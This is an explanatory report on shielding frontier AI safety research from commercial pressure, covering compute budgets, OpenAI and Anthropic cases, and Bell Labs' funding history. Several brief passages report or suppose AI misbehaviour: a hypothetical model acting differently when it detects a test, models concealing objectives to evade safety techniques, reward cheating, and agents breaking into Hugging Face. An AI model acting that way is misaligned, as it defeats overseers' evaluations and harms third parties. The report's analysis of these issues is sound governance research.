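# Separating frontier AI research from revenue pressure

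## What is to be separated from what

Frontier AI developers build the most capable AI models of their day and sell access to them. Examples include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Sales and investors' money pay for their research, and that research produces the next products to sell. Some of the research looks for dangers in the models, and its findings can delay a sale. Because research and sales are linked in these ways, proposals for structural separation would use lasting arrangements of money, law, staff or authority to shield research from revenue pressure. Revenue pressure is the influence of expected sales, investors and rivals' launches on what an organisation does and when.

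### How a frontier developer works

To build a model, engineers first train a program on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well what comes next (pre-training), then reward it for good answers and finished tasks (reinforcement learning). Both steps use compute, the computing power a developer needs to train, run and test its models. Developers test the model throughout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages with increasingly wide access: research, where the model runs in closed-off environments; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, where customers get it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

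A developer continues its research while selling its product, and both run on the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research (making models stronger), and safety research. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Safety tests therefore compete with other work for chip time.

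Gan calculates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. The share for safety is harder to determine. In one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research, according to company figures reported in Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. It also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than a very large training run, so a small share is not by itself a sign of neglect, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026).

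As for who pays, Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 shows that it had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first six months of the year and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The company must book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use, and must pay for it even if a model ships late. One set of contracts, with SpaceX.AI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once the supplier has delivered everything, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. That is roughly twice what Anthropic spent per month on all compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year.

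Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, out of $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. With that much cash, it does not need any single launch to pay its suppliers. The pressure to launch by a particular date probably comes more from investors' hopes of growth and rivals' launches than from a need to cover bills.

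### Safety research and the decisions around it

Frontier research is work on building and understanding the most capable models, including training runs. Safety research is the part that looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour in models and for ways to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Alignment*, a safety team's web page, lists methods and data for training a model to be honest and harmless, and tests of whether it stays that way under a broad range of circumstances. Anthropic's 6% also includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

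Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. A method for catching a model that cheats on its training tasks makes the model both safer and a better product. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, and that outsiders can measure compute more easily than they can tell the two kinds of research apart. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job so that auditors can check how much computing goes into making models stronger. They needed a supplement to specify which activities count.

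A safety-relevant research decision is a choice about what to test, how much compute and time to use, whether to report a finding, or whether to delay or stop a model because of it. Decisions to stop or delay sometimes become public, but choices about what to test, and for how long, rarely do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would require them to justify continuing. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and says it did so independently of any security incidents.

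Decisions about reporting are the easiest to overlook. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That may be a good safety reason, since a faster rival can be dangerous too. But a company would also want these redactions for commercial reasons, and an outside reader cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

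### Four channels

A channel is a route by which revenue pressure reaches a research decision. There are four to consider.

The research **budget**, including compute, is to be separated from the product budget. Otherwise, if the product team runs short of chips in the week before a launch, a safety test waits until some come free. The amounts can be large. OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

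**Pay and career.** A researcher who owns shares in the company and has seen colleagues promoted for shipping on time may be a little quicker to dismiss an odd test result as noise.

Revenue pressure can reach researchers through information shared between them and commercial staff. A product manager who reads a draft test report may ask for a milder word in the summary before the board sees it. A research team that knows the launch date may choose questions it can answer by then.

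**Authority.** The executive responsible for sales also decides whether testing is finished. Developers have tried to loosen this link at board level. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that generally elects a majority of the directors and whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake. The founders get 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

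### The launch case

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model on 1 March and expects it to earn $50 million a week. On 8 February a safety team, which has 3% of the company's compute, finds that the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test. The model's good results on other safety tests may therefore show only how it behaves when tested. The team asks for six weeks and double the compute. Agreeing would delay the launch by three weeks, to 22 March, and cost the company $150 million in expected revenue, and everyone who can approve the request owns company shares.

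| Channel | How it bears on the launch case |
|---|---|
| Budget | The extra 3% of compute has to come from customers or from the training of the next model. |
| Pay and career | The safety researchers' own shares may lose value if the launch slips. |
| Information | The team knows the date and the price of missing it when it decides how much to ask for and how alarming to sound. |
| Authority | Each person who can grant the request gains from refusing it. |

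The figures are plausible. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, so it is a smaller share of all its compute, which makes the invented 3% fairly close to a real number. The $150 million is, if anything, modest. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day, so a developer of that size would lose less than a day's revenue. If it still refused, the more likely reasons would be a rival's launch in the same month, or promises to customers and investors about the date.

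Management could also compromise by quadrupling the team's compute and keeping the date. Three weeks at 12% of compute provides the same chip time as six weeks at 6%, and the three weeks up to 1 March cost nothing in sales. This works if the remaining job is to run many tests in parallel, but not if the researchers need time to understand an odd result before they know which test to run next. On 8 February nobody can be sure which is the case, and the judgment will tend to come from whoever has the most to gain from one of the two answers.

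### The argument in five premises

The case for separation needs all of the following to be true.

1. Commercial deadlines distort safety-relevant research decisions.
2. They do so through the four channels.
3. A structure can close those channels.
4. It stays closed when that is expensive.
5. Closing it costs less safety than it gains.

A refusal in the launch case would not establish the first premise, because managers with no shares might also judge the existing tests good enough. Distortion means that the same people, with the same evidence, would have answered differently if the three weeks had cost nothing, and outsiders can seldom observe that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but no court has yet tested the allegation.

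The premise about channels has a gap that no arrangement inside one company can fill, because rivals' launches are public. A researcher with a fixed salary, a guaranteed budget and full authority still reads the news, and may conclude that a careful developer who falls behind leaves the field to careless ones. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and afterwards cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards across the industry. Here revenue pressure takes the form of an argument, perhaps a sincere one, which internal separation does not block.

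Four main designs might close the channels. A protected budget fixes research money by a rule or a long commitment, so that it does not depend on the success of the next product. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, is the usual model. OpenAI made a promise of this type in 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had then secured, spread over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. A separate legal entity is a company, trust or non-profit with its own directors and legal duties, even where another body owns or funds it. An information barrier is a set of rules that stops one part of a firm from learning what another part knows, or from lobbying it. A ring-fence is a legal duty to keep one activity in its own unit inside a group, with limits on the money, services, staff and risk that cross between that unit and the rest. British law requires this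 of large retail banks. Dealings across a ring-fence normally have to be at arm's length, on the terms that two unrelated firms would agree to.

Sceptics have their strongest case against the premise about expense. OpenAI's September pause shows that a developer can accept a competitive disadvantage for a while. But its leaders chose to pause, and a structure is needed when leaders would rather not. Suppose the model in the launch case earned $500 million a week and a rival planned to launch on 10 March. An arrangement that held with $150 million at stake but gave way at $1.5 billion would have failed when it was needed.

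Even a structure that never gave way to revenue pressure could fail the last premise, because separation has safety drawbacks as well as financial costs. Researchers who want to know why a model behaves oddly need its newest version, its training records and the colleagues who trained it. Rules that keep product managers away from the safety team can also cut the team off from those colleagues.

### Three separations that are easy to confuse

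People who call for "separating safety from profit" may mean any of three things, and each leads to a different result in the launch case.

The broadest option is to separate research from product, so that the people who build and study models have their own budget and work apart from the people who sell them. This would stop the sales team from taking the safety team's chips. But it would help less than it seems to, because on Gan's reading of the accounts, most of Anthropic's compute spending already goes to things other than serving paying customers. The safety team's strongest competitor for chips is often the next training run, which would also be in the research division. And a research division racing a rival's would be under as much pressure from the rival's launches as a sales team is.

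Separating safety research from other research draws the line around the team with the 3% instead. That team could then have its own managers and a guaranteed share of compute, and would not have to ask for a doubling in February. But the border between safety research and other research is blurred, so someone must decide, project by project, what counts, and the label becomes valuable once it brings funding. This separation also doesn't change who decides whether to launch. A well-funded team could finish its tests early and report a serious problem, and the shareholders could still release the model.

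The last possibility is to separate the decision from the people who gain from it. Researchers stay next to the model and its builders, and only the decision right moves, meaning the recognised authority to make a given choice, such as delaying a launch. In the launch case, someone with no shares and no sales target would decide on the six-week delay. This option needs the least reorganisation and disrupts the research least. Its weakness is that this person can rule only on requests they receive. If the team had lacked the compute to run its test before 8 February, or had been too worried about its shares to write up the result, there would have been no request.

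## Do commercial deadlines change research decisions at AI developers?

Developers do not publish the compute requests that their executives refused, and tests that nobody proposed leave no record. Outsiders have to rely on company documents, statements by named people, and journalists' accounts from anonymous sources. Anyone can check a document, and named critics risk their reputations, but readers of an anonymous account have to trust the journalist. Most of the detailed accounts concern OpenAI, so they are a poor guide to other developers.

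### Compute credits at OpenAI

The fullest account of how commercial pressure affects research through budgets relies on anonymous sources. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to 10 current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the article, as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Several people close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models were often refused or given too little compute to test their ideas.

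Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this on the record. He said that long-term, foundational research still receives most of the company's compute and investment, with hundreds of projects that extend beyond any single product, but he gave no figures. He and the 10 employees could all be right, because training the next language model is both research and product development. Chen's claim would be true even at a company that kept its research budget intact but spent nearly all of it on one line of work.

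According to the employees, the teams that felt short of resources included those behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images and are products themselves. OpenAI was favouring its main product over everything else, including its other products, so a wall between research and products would not have helped the Sora team.

The best-known case is that of Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI who left in January 2026 after seven years. Publicly, he said only that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". People close to him told the Financial Times that he had asked for more staff and compute to work on continual learning (a model's ability to learn from new data without losing what it already knows), that leaders had refused, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to people familiar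 with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing design of language models more promising. A chief scientist with no commercial rivals or shares in the company might have made the same scientific judgment. But it also suited OpenAI's main product, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced him.

### The 20% promise

The most important case for safety research is OpenAI's July 2023 promise of 20% of its compute to a new team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

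Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That month OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Fortune also reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to its promised share of compute and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. This is the only case in the record on safety research that has a public promise, a named account from one of the two people it was made to, and anonymous support for that account.

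The wording of the promise also weakened it. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount that shrinks as a share of the total when the company buys more. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, a team that received everything promised would have had 10% of it in 2024 and 2.5% in 2026. And because the promise ran for four years, OpenAI could have answered any complaint before the middle of 2027 by saying that the rest was still to come.

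This evidence doesn't establish why managers refused. Leike blamed products, but the teams training the next model wanted the same chips, and they would have wanted them even if the company had no customers.

### Time to test

Launch dates can also leave too little time for research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight unnamed people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, instead of the months they once had. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 before its April 2025 release, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time.

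OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. As in the launch case, this helps with tests that can run in parallel, but not with dangers that people notice only after weeks of use.

In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, which outperformed OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Everyone in the company then knew what the leadership wanted and roughly how soon, which is the simplest form of the information channel. The Financial Times' sources did not connect the code red with any safety test that OpenAI shortened or dropped, so it is evidence only about priorities in general.

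Besides sales pressure, the speed of AI-assisted development can shorten testing time. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus for investors that AI that helps to build its successor could speed up development so much that the company would not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard new models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

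Tests are also getting harder to interpret. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". A company in that position needs more testing time per model just as models are arriving faster. Revenue pressure did not create this problem, but it makes it harder to take the extra time.

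### What companies publish

Published papers are another kind of evidence, and anyone can count them. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort these by topic. They also searched all titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, such as "clinician", "misinformation" or "addictive". To avoid counting joint papers twice, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

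By this count, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas. Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study. The percentages below come from their table of topics and are shares of all the generative AI papers from each group.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
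| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

Relative to their output, companies published about a third as much as universities on misinformation and twice as much on errors. Customers notice errors and complain about them, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers. This pattern is what one would expect if sales guided the choice of topics, but the numbers are small enough that a handful of papers could change it.

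But universities, which have no launch dates, also gave these areas only 6% of their papers. Strauss and colleagues say one reason is that outside researchers cannot get data on how people use the products. They also attribute the companies' choices partly to many researchers' belief that the gravest danger lies in the model itself and its possible autonomy. Researchers who believe this will study models in the laboratory regardless of revenue pressure.

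The data also have gaps. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports developers issue with new models, which describe many of their safety tests. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and their keyword search misses any paper whose abstract uses other words. A publication count also cannot distinguish research that a company never did from research it did not publish. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

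Their figures favour the companies on safety and reliability, which made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended, which is most of what safety research means here. The number of papers therefore does not show that deadlines are crowding out safety research, though they may be.

### Resignations and dismissals

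Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026 and spoke under their own names. Both made narrower claims than that revenue had overtaken safety, although commentators have often cited them as proof of it.

When Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, she published an essay in the New York Times about advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News quotes her as saying that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor", including medical fears and relationship troubles, and that an advertising business built on it could create incentives to influence them in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She thought the erosion of OpenAI's principles "may already be underway". Her warning is about a business model, and it relates to research only through the missing tools, which somebody would have to pay to develop.

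Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote in his farewell letter that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen this in himself and in society as well as in the company (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). The Decoder links his departure to Anthropic's need to raise billions of dollars, but the quoted passages do not mention money. In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". In the statements that journalists quoted, neither researcher identified a test, a finding or a delay that a commercial deadline had changed.

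Two lesser-known departures from OpenAI relate more closely to research decisions. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested when he left in 2025 that the company was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted it, a complaint about what OpenAI reports. Andrea Vallone led research on how OpenAI's models should behave. Two unnamed people said she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. She joined Anthropic and did not respond to a request for comment.

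The dispute that bears most directly on the career channel began around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which examined the attack from outside OpenAI with another research group. He wrote that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he also said talking to METR had been his job, and that he believed the real reason was his months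 of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI denies this. It says the three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Wang's account differs from her colleagues'. She said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still do because the IT department had failed to remove access she once had for her work. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that OpenAI also spoke of a breach of trust that the three had not mentioned, and that it did not say whether it had told them what the breach was.

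Nobody in this dispute has alleged that a launch date or sales target led to the dismissals. The dismissals matter here because of their effect on the researchers who remain. Wang wrote that the message to colleagues was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". If colleagues believe her, they will report less, even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Slight commercial pressure could then be enough to stop them from reporting a finding.

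### The stock-market listings

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, and within the same fortnight both released new flagship models and filed for stock-market listings (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027 (CNA, *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion.

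Anthropic's prospectus is the best documentary evidence of the pressure to launch on time. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay, like the one in the launch case, would use up nearly a quarter of those six months if rivals kept to their own schedules. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. The company has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, almost 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. It has enough cash to withstand one late launch, but it is counting on continued successful launches to pay for those contracts.

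Still, this is evidence of an incentive, which a company can resist. Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from later lawsuits, so they list what might go wrong, whether or not it has. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He argued that the money made this easier, and it may, since a company with another $79 billion can afford to wait. But shareholders who paid for growth will want it, and employees who own shares can now check on any trading day what a delay has cost. Mowshowitz, who read the whole prospectus, concluded that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects the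 rest of the industry to slow down with it.

### Other explanations

Every AI laboratory is short of chips and has to refuse most of what its researchers ask for, so a refusal alone is not evidence that commercial pressure distorted a decision. Timing provides some weak evidence. OpenAI's staff described the shift towards language models in the months around the code red, when Google and Anthropic were gaining on ChatGPT and OpenAI had to justify a $500 billion valuation to investors. A change of mind for purely scientific reasons could have come at any time, so it would be a coincidence if it came then. But a rival's success is also scientific evidence. When Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model, executives had good reason to think that language models could still improve.

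The bias in hearing mainly from people who left is harder to correct. Unhappy employees leave and give interviews, while contented ones stay and have little reason to speak publicly. But those who stay also own shares and have managers, so their silence is weak evidence that they are content. Some of the Financial Times' 10 sources in February still worked at OpenAI. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand current employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to set a slower pace of development, which suggests that they did not expect their employers to slow down alone. Wang counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of everyone at the frontier developers. The rest may have disagreed, or may have agreed but preferred not to sign.

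### How far the evidence goes

There is good evidence that commercial rivalry changes capability research, at least at OpenAI. Ten people described the shift, and the company's chief executive declared the emergency. Chen's reply was about research as a whole and did not address the complaint from people working outside language models. It is less certain that the shift distorted research, because Pachocki may have been right about the science.

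The evidence that commercial deadlines change decisions about **safety research** is moderate and comes mostly from 2023 to 2025. Leike is the one named source for the broken compute promise, and METR is the one named source for the shorter testing times. The claims that managers refused the chips and that rivalry cut the testing rest on anonymous accounts. As evidence against the premise, OpenAI paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026, and it says that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Deadlines more likely than not cut into safety testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. Nobody has shown publicly that they changed a safety decision at Anthropic, where the evidence consists of incentives and one departing researcher's general remark about pressure.

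Of the ways commercial pressure can affect research decisions, budget and authority are the best documented. At OpenAI they are nearly the same thing, because the executives who worry about ChatGPT's rivals also allocate computing credits. There is almost no evidence on pay. Nobody in these accounts says that the value of their shares changed their judgment, but few people would notice if it had.

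Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. OpenAI's researchers have to apply for compute, so the company presumably has a record of who asked, when, and what the answer was. An outside evaluator could compare the dates when safety teams were refused compute with the launch calendar to see whether refusals cluster in the weeks before a release.

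## Research paid for at a distance from products: Bell Labs and after

If OpenAI's safety researchers lost chips because executives wanted to use the chips elsewhere, an obvious remedy is a budget that executives cannot redirect. Bell Labs had something close to this for almost 60 years, and people who want to shelter AI research from the market often cite it as the model. Its researchers' freedom depended on an unusual source of money and was more limited than its reputation suggests.

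### How the telephone bill paid for research

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran the American telephone network as a near-monopoly known as the Bell System. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes the system as it stood in 1956. AT&T was the holding company, and its operating companies controlled 85% of the country's local telephone facilities and 98% of the long-distance ones. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, which built it with technology from Bell Labs. Bell Labs had been a separate company since 1925, and AT&T and Western Electric each owned half, according to Wikipedia's *Nokia Bell Labs*.

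Western Electric, one of Bell Labs' two owners, paid the staff who developed products for it to manufacture. AT&T, the other owner, paid the staff who did research and systems engineering, with money from telephone customers' monthly bills, as the encyclopedia article *Bell Labs* explains.

Each operating company had a contract with AT&T that let it use the Bell patents. Most paid AT&T a charge on their service revenue, and part of that money supported Bell Labs. State regulators approved this arrangement, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Once regulators accept such a charge as a cost of telephone service, the company can include it in the price of a call.

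Two features of the monopoly kept research funding steady. Customers had no other telephone company to go to, so adding a few cents to their bills for physics could not drive them away. AT&T also worked under rate-of-return regulation, which lets a company charge enough to cover its approved costs and earn a set return on its investment. Such a company gains little from closing a laboratory because regulators will eventually pass the saving on to customers as lower prices, whereas a company in a competitive market keeps the saving at least until its rivals overtake it.

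Secure funding let managers plan 10 or 20 years ahead, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T*. The Labs' researchers produced the transistor, the laser, the solar cell and information theory (the mathematics of how much information a signal can carry). They also produced much that AT&T never used. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 1934 federal investigation that found Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using 4,225 of them.

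Few of the staff worked in this way. Noll (2015), in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, puts the Research Area at 10% of Bell Labs. The Labs employed more than 25,000 people in 1982, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, a magazine article from the time of the break-up, so the Research Area had perhaps 2,500. Noll had earlier counted only 1,200 researchers across the Bell companies in 1981, a figure the National Research Council reproduces. The difference is probably technicians and support staff. About 30% of the Labs' employees worked at Western Electric's factories. Most of Bell Labs was therefore a development organisation that worked closely with products and was funded by them.

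Systems engineers linked the researchers to the developers by studying what the network would need and which new technology was worth turning into equipment. AT&T paid them from the same funds as the researchers, so the manufacturer was not paying the people who set the requirements. AT&T also owned the manufacturer, so the engineers were not fully independent. But AT&T would operate the equipment itself for decades, so it would pay for a faulty switch. An AI developer sells its models to others, and some of the harm from a faulty model falls on people who never bought anything.

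Noll writes that managers at Bell Labs encouraged researchers to pursue new areas of science with the long-term aim of improving communications. AT&T was so large and did so many things that it could expect some part of the company to find a use for almost any discovery.

The monopoly that paid for this research also delayed its use. According to the National Research Council, the Bell System was under little pressure to improve its services quickly, and it adopted several of the Labs' inventions late or not at all. Until the government stepped in, it did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to their lines.

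### The 1956 consent decree

In 1949 the American government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Department of Defense, which considered Bell vital to national defence, lobbied hard against a break-up. In 1956 the government and AT&T settled through a consent decree, an agreement that a court makes binding. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return it had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

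To measure how the free patents affected other inventors, Watzinger and colleagues compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's with how often they cited similar patents that Bell did not own. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the rise: their citations went up by 32%, against about 6% for large, established companies. Citations did not increase within telecommunications, because Bell's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and a competitor had nobody to sell to. The 17% comes from the 2017 working paper. In the study published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

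The decree was also an accidental test of how well the protected budget shielded research from commercial pressure. It removed a commercial reason for research, since Bell could no longer earn royalties on its existing patents or enter the new industries its scientists were making possible. A company that depended on such income would have cut back sharply. Bell's own follow-on patenting fell only a little, and Watzinger and colleagues think this was most likely because regulators still guaranteed its return. But Bell's research shifted towards telecommunications, the one business it was still allowed to be in.

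### The break-up of 1984

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the suit led to a breakup. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies and stopped paying the fee that had supported Bell Labs. AT&T kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and most of the Labs. The same day, the New York Times warned that Bell Labs' funding might shrink and that it might turn to short-term product development.

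Judging by patents, the country gained more from letting competitors in than it lost at Bell Labs. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared fields where Bell had been active with similar fields where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year than the comparison predicted (uncertainty range 7% to 31%). Inventors also worked on a wider range of technical approaches. Bell's own patenting fell by 24%, or about 107 patents a year, but the number of its most important patents did not fall.

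However, the comparison covers only patents filed up to 1990, and patents are a poor record of basic science. The National Research Council looked at a longer period and was more pessimistic. AT&T still funded Bell Labs from a charge on its own telephone revenue, but it now had to compete with MCI and Sprint, prices were falling, and regulators wanted it to lose market share. The council dates the decline of long-term, open-ended research at Bell Labs from this point.

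The decline was slow and hard to see in the totals. Noll counted 1,200 researchers at the Bell companies in 1981, about 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. The companies' spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. The council calls this significant growth but does not mention inflation. American consumer prices nearly doubled over those 20 years, so if the figures are unadjusted, spending hardly grew. In either case, a company can maintain its research and development budget while shifting the work from the needs of the next 20 years to those of the next two.

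Each of the successor companies tried its own way of paying for research:

- The regional companies jointly founded a laboratory called Bellcore and agreed to support it for an initial five to seven years. Later they sold it to SAIC, an engineering contractor. Bellcore then had to find customers elsewhere, and its research programme changed radically.
- AT&T split again at the end of 1995. Its equipment business became Lucent Technologies, which took the Bell Labs name and most of the staff. About a quarter of the research staff stayed with AT&T to work on what a service company would need.
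- Lucent spent about 1% of its revenue on Bell Labs, plus some government contracts. The council thought this might count as best practice for a large equipment maker. The rule held, but the money shrank as Lucent did, and part of it went on incremental work for current customers.

Lucent's case is the most useful one for AI because reformers usually ask for a fixed percentage of sales. If a company promises its laboratory 1% of sales and sales fall from $30 billion to $10 billion, the laboratory loses two-thirds of that money even though the company has kept its promise.

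### What other companies' laboratories show

Large American companies in many industries moved in the same direction as Bell. In *Killing the Golden Goose?*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2015) counted the scientific journal articles that company scientists published between 1980 and 2007. The number fell in a range of industries, though not in biotechnology, while companies' patenting rose. Stock-market investors also came to value a company's published science less, but valued its patents as much as before.

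Arora and colleagues checked whether companies were publishing less simply because they had become more secretive. Secretive companies would first stop publishing applied work, which is the most useful to competitors, but publication fell most steeply in basic science and in the most influential journals. Science had not become less useful to inventors either, since patents cited it as often as before. Companies in industries facing more Chinese imports cut their science and patented more, and companies that narrowed their range of businesses published much less. Bell's history fits both patterns, as it faced competition in 1984 and had been split into several smaller companies by 1996.

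In the published version, *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) attribute part of the decline to newer companies that publish little, but find that established research companies also cut back. Knott and Vinokurova (2021), in *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, doubt the whole account. They used directories of research laboratories from 1975 to 1997 and found no fall in the number of corporate laboratories. Having a laboratory made a company's research spending less productive, but by an amount too small to matter. They call their paper very preliminary. Both findings can be right, because a company can keep a laboratory open while the people in it do less science. The directories also end in 1997, when the Bell companies had more researchers than ever before, while the publication counts continue for another ten years.

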